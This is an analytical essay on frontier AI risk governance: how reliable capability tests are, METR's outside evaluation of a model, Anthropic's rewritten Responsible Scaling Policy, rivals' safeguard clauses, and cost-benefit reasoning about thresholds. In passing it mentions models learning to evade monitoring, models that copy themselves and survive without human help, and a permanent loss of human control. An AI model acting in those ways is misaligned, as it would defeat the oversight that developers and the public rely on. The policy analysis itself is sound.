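Even if any one test is unreliable, an evaluation tier can rely on several. If each test misses 20% of dangerous models and the errors are independent, three tests together miss only 0.8%. Using more tests also produces more false positives. If each test flags 20% of harmless models, 49% of harmless models will be flagged by at least one of the three. That may be acceptable for a first screen. However, the errors are often not independent. Three hacking tests with the same small token budget, for example, could all miss the same model. Combining different kinds of evidence,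 such as a compute count, a test with a large budget and a test after training the model on examples, would reduce false negatives more than adding similar tests.

Outside evaluators can help with this because they use their own methods and do not profit from an early release. But they depend on the developer for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also says checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

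The most effective response is to treat "cannot rule out" as a positive result, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Developers then need convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability before they clear it, so a weak or unstable test is no longer enough. This also fits the reasoning behind having two thresholds, because a developer should act on the first result if a follow-up test cannot change the decision. The drawback is that developers will restrict some harmless models, and as models improve, developers may be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any of them.

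The policy also depends on how much evidence the evaluator requires to rule out an ability. METR had no robust measurement of Sol's time horizon, but it considered the other benchmark scores and the long-term trend sufficient to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An evaluator who required a robust measurement would have had to treat Sol as a positive.

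## Should AI action thresholds be fixed in advance?

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, it had not yet specified the safeguards that its framework required for such a model. It therefore had to decide what was safe enough while a valuable product was waiting for release. To fix an action threshold in advance, a developer has to decide what counts as reaching it, and what must happen then, before any model does. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in 2023, and it withdrew much of it in February 2026, so its experience is relevant to most of the arguments.

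### What an early line can achieve

By the time a company has tested a model, it has paid for the training run and may have customers waiting, so it has a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit set beforehand helps prevent this motivated reasoning. Such a limit also makes a company more likely to act on its own risk estimates.

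When a threshold is published in advance, staff know what to prepare. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons needed "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says this requirement led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

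Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very much like the policy, although he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. This is an insider's judgement, and we cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy.

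Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against a fixed rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Both lapses were small, and they could be identified as lapses only because there was a written rule.

Rivals can copy a published threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Anthropic also expected that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act too, but it says this mostly did not happen.

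### Deriving the threshold from an acceptable risk

A capability threshold can be set at the wrong level even if it is public and fixed. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to start with a risk threshold, which limits the acceptable risk of a particular harm. The company then models how someone could use its system to cause that harm, works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and chooses safeguards to bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

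**Illustration.** Suppose that a model may add no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Twenty people a year seriously attempt one, and without AI each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. The limit allows the model to raise each attacker's chance by

(1 / 10,000) / 20 = 1 in 200,000

That is half the original chance, so a model reaches the capability threshold when it makes an attacker 50% more likely to succeed. A model that made success ten times as likely would add a risk of 18 in 10,000 a year, and its safeguards would have to prevent about 94% of that added risk.

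But nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. If the number is 200, the threshold falls to a 5% improvement, which is far too small for a laboratory trial with 153 novices to detect. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend margins of safety for this kind of uncertainty and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. A developer whose best guess is 20 attackers but who cannot rule out 200 would calculate with 200. With that margin, almost any useful biology assistant might exceed the threshold, which is tolerable only if the safeguards impose little burden.

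The calculation is also easy to manipulate. A company that halved its estimate of the number of attackers would double the improvement it was allowed to give each of them. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. They would use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them.

### No dose-response relation

AI developers cannot convert a test score into expected deaths the way EPA converts a dose of arsenic into a cancer risk, so critics can fairly ask what a numerical limit would be based on.

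Other industries set precise limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure in a century. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. EPA uses the same two numbers for cancer risk at contaminated sites, but applies them to a whole lifetime. Over 70 years, the upper British limit would add up to a 0.7% risk of death. So even with good data, regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

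Engineers can test aircraft parts and count past failures, but there is no series of AI-enabled catastrophes to count. One reply is that regulators of chemicals and radiation also set limits before they were certain. EPA used its slope factor for arsenic for decades before raising it twentyfold in 2025, and regulators still assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses.

This reply is only partly convincing, because those regulators could at least measure exposure. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the number of would-be attackers who use it and how much it helps them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can learn some of this by monitoring users, but it loses that ability once someone steals the weights. When the uncertainty is this large, it makes sense to set a cautious line that triggers inexpensive safeguards, but a precise line that triggers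 a drastic response is hard to justify.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

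The ambiguity hardly mattered for the ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic treated doubt as a positive result and applied them, considering the burden reasonable. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The ambiguity was a bigger problem when Anthropic tried to persuade others, since "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument to make to a competitor or a government.

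The threshold for AI that automates AI research has been even harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, which it reworded in April and revised in July.

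Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, a ninefold gain in all, doubled speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. The threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but a chip shortage slows it by as much. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

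A developer can respond to the ambiguity by fixing the burden of proof instead of the test. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it dropped its prespecified tests and required itself to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. This works well for safeguards that are easy enough to apply when in doubt, but badly when the consequence is a pause that could lose the company its place in the market.

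Karnofsky says that declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest lines could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a severe consequence fixed in advance can bias the assessment that is supposed to trigger it. This objection is strong if the company that would have to pause also decides whether it must, but much weaker if someone else decides.

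### What Anthropic gave up

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had presented the policy as a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without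 pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

| | Until February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold without the matching safeguards | Pause until they are in place | Promised delay only in two situations, otherwise at Anthropic's discretion |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | At least as strong as ASL-3 |
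| Security against state-backed theft | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | A required standard for each threshold | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
| Public assessment of risk | Reports on specific abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

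Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it would delay until it matched them. Both promises cover only models past the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

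Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at GovAI, at first disliked the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

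In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thinks the company was right to say so openly. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable but wants Anthropic held to account for breaking it. Mowshowitz also quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who concedes that the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop but maintains that the new commitments still have some force. *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, in Enterprise AI World, quotes Chris Painter of METR, who said the change shows that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with the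 models.

The episode is strong evidence that a company will not keep to a voluntary threshold it can rewrite, but weaker evidence against setting thresholds at all. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped requirements it had not yet had to meet. The part of the policy that worked had a near-term target, known safeguards and a moderate cost.

### When rivals do not follow

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one careful company cannot keep the overall risk low. If it pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on leading models. Three large developers include some version of this argument in their policies.

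| Policy | Effect of a rival's conduct | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | May lower the safeguards it requires if a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable ones | Rigorous confirmation, a public statement, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
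| Anthropic, since 2026 | Adopts the strictest measures only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead | If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve |
| Google | May accept weaker safeguards if equally capable models are poorly protected | Release must add little risk |

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions, but one of them, staying more protective than a rival, is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards. The main constraint is therefore the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

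Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its default safeguards, although the change looks small because the old policy also had an escape clause. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them on evidence that rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them on evidence that rivals are careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether rivals are careful, and in those cases the weaker safeguards now apply.

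A threshold would solve this problem if it bound every developer rather than only one company. Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic is obliged, by its own logic, to campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary coordination could replace law, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

### Lines that license and lines that move

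The FDA's aflatoxin level gave producers little reason to reduce contamination that was already below it, and a capability threshold could have the same effect. A company might treat every model below the threshold as approved and stop looking for cheap ways to make it safer. British nuclear regulators avoid this by requiring operators whose risk falls between their two limits to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. Anthropic has a much milder duty of this kind, since it must explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

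Raman and colleagues also point out that company thresholds mostly concern catastrophes such as a biological attack, and leave out discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption. These harms can build up across many systems without any single model crossing a threshold.

A company may also change a threshold when a model reaches it. Google has a provision for raising an alert threshold after a review. This is reasonable for a screening level, because the review may show that the level was too low. Raising an action threshold is more serious because it removes a duty to intervene.

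Anthropic has changed its action thresholds and the safeguards they require more than once. In October 2024 it changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help from an action level to a screening level, which it called a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few insiders would hardly affect this.

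Both explanations may be correct, and some rules do need to change. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. But when a company loosens a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a flaw or backing out of a commitment. Anthropic's board must approve policy changes, and the company publishes them with reasons, but it may do so on the day they take effect. Anthropic could make backing out harder by announcing any looser action threshold months ahead, obtaining outside approval, and applying the old threshold to models already under assessment.

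### Who should set the number

Developers know most about their models, but they profit from a lenient threshold while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set thresholds, because the task involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how cautious to be under uncertainty. Technical knowledge cannot settle those questions. Raman and colleagues want developers, governments, academics and civil society to deliberate together. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to identify thresholds for severe AI risks.

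Regulators can be slow. EPA took 33 years to lower its action level for lead in water, while Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after February 2026. A standards body could update technical tests faster, but its experts often come from the industry and are not elected to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

A legislature or regulator could set the acceptable risk, a standards body could translate it into abilities and tests and revise these every year, and an independent assessor could decide whether a model had crossed the line. The developer would choose the safeguards and have to show that they worked. Dividing the work this way would remove much of the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because the people who stood to lose from a positive finding would no longer make it. Anthropic's current policy similarly says that third parties should ideally decide which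 developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Would restricting a model do more good than harm?

After a nuclear accident, authorities justify a protective measure by the dose it averts. The same rule for an AI model would be:

net benefit = (expected harm without the restriction − expected harm with it) − cost of the restriction

Suppose that a model could enable an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion. Safeguards would remove 90% of the added risk and cost $30 million a year, including the value of the harmless requests they block. Withholding the model would remove all of the added risk but give up benefits worth $500 million a year.

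If the added chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $100 million. Safeguards avert $90 million of it for $30 million, so they are worthwhile. Withholding the model would avert another $10 million but cost another $470 million. Safeguards are worth their cost when the chance is above about one in 3,000, and withholding becomes the better choice only above about one in 21. The two responses need separate action levels for the same reason that sheltering and evacuation do.

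A decision-maker only needs to know whether the probability is above or below each level. If experts' estimates run from one in 2,000 to one in 100, the company should release the model with safeguards. But if they run from one in 100,000 to one in 10, the calculation can't show what the company should do. For many AI risks, a range that reflects the actual uncertainty may be that wide.

The decision-maker also has to know what attackers would do instead. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards and four-fifths of the attackers would switch to it, leaving the total danger unchanged.

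| Who applies safeguards | Harm averted a year | Cost a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One company | $18 million | $30 million | −$12 million |
| Both companies | $90 million | $60 million | $30 million |

Each company, applying the rule alone, would correctly conclude that its safeguards were not worth their cost, yet society would gain if both had them. Once one company has safeguards, the other's avert a further $72 million in harm for $30 million, so in this example a promise to match a careful rival is sensible. But the companies do not pay for the deaths, so unless a law required the spending, a company might save the $30 million even if its rival was careful.

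If a rival will release an equally capable model in six months, withholding this one prevents at most six months of harm, unless people use the delay to protect themselves, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model can find. Withholding it may also forfeit uses that prevent harm, since a model that can find those flaws can help defenders fix them.

The rule is least suited to irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. A price per life is little help in valuing them, and nobody could revise the threshold after a mistake. The IAEA put the prevention of severe radiation injuries ahead of any weighing of costs, rather than relying on averted dose alone. An upper limit for AI could work the same way, imposing a duty to stop regardless of the cost.
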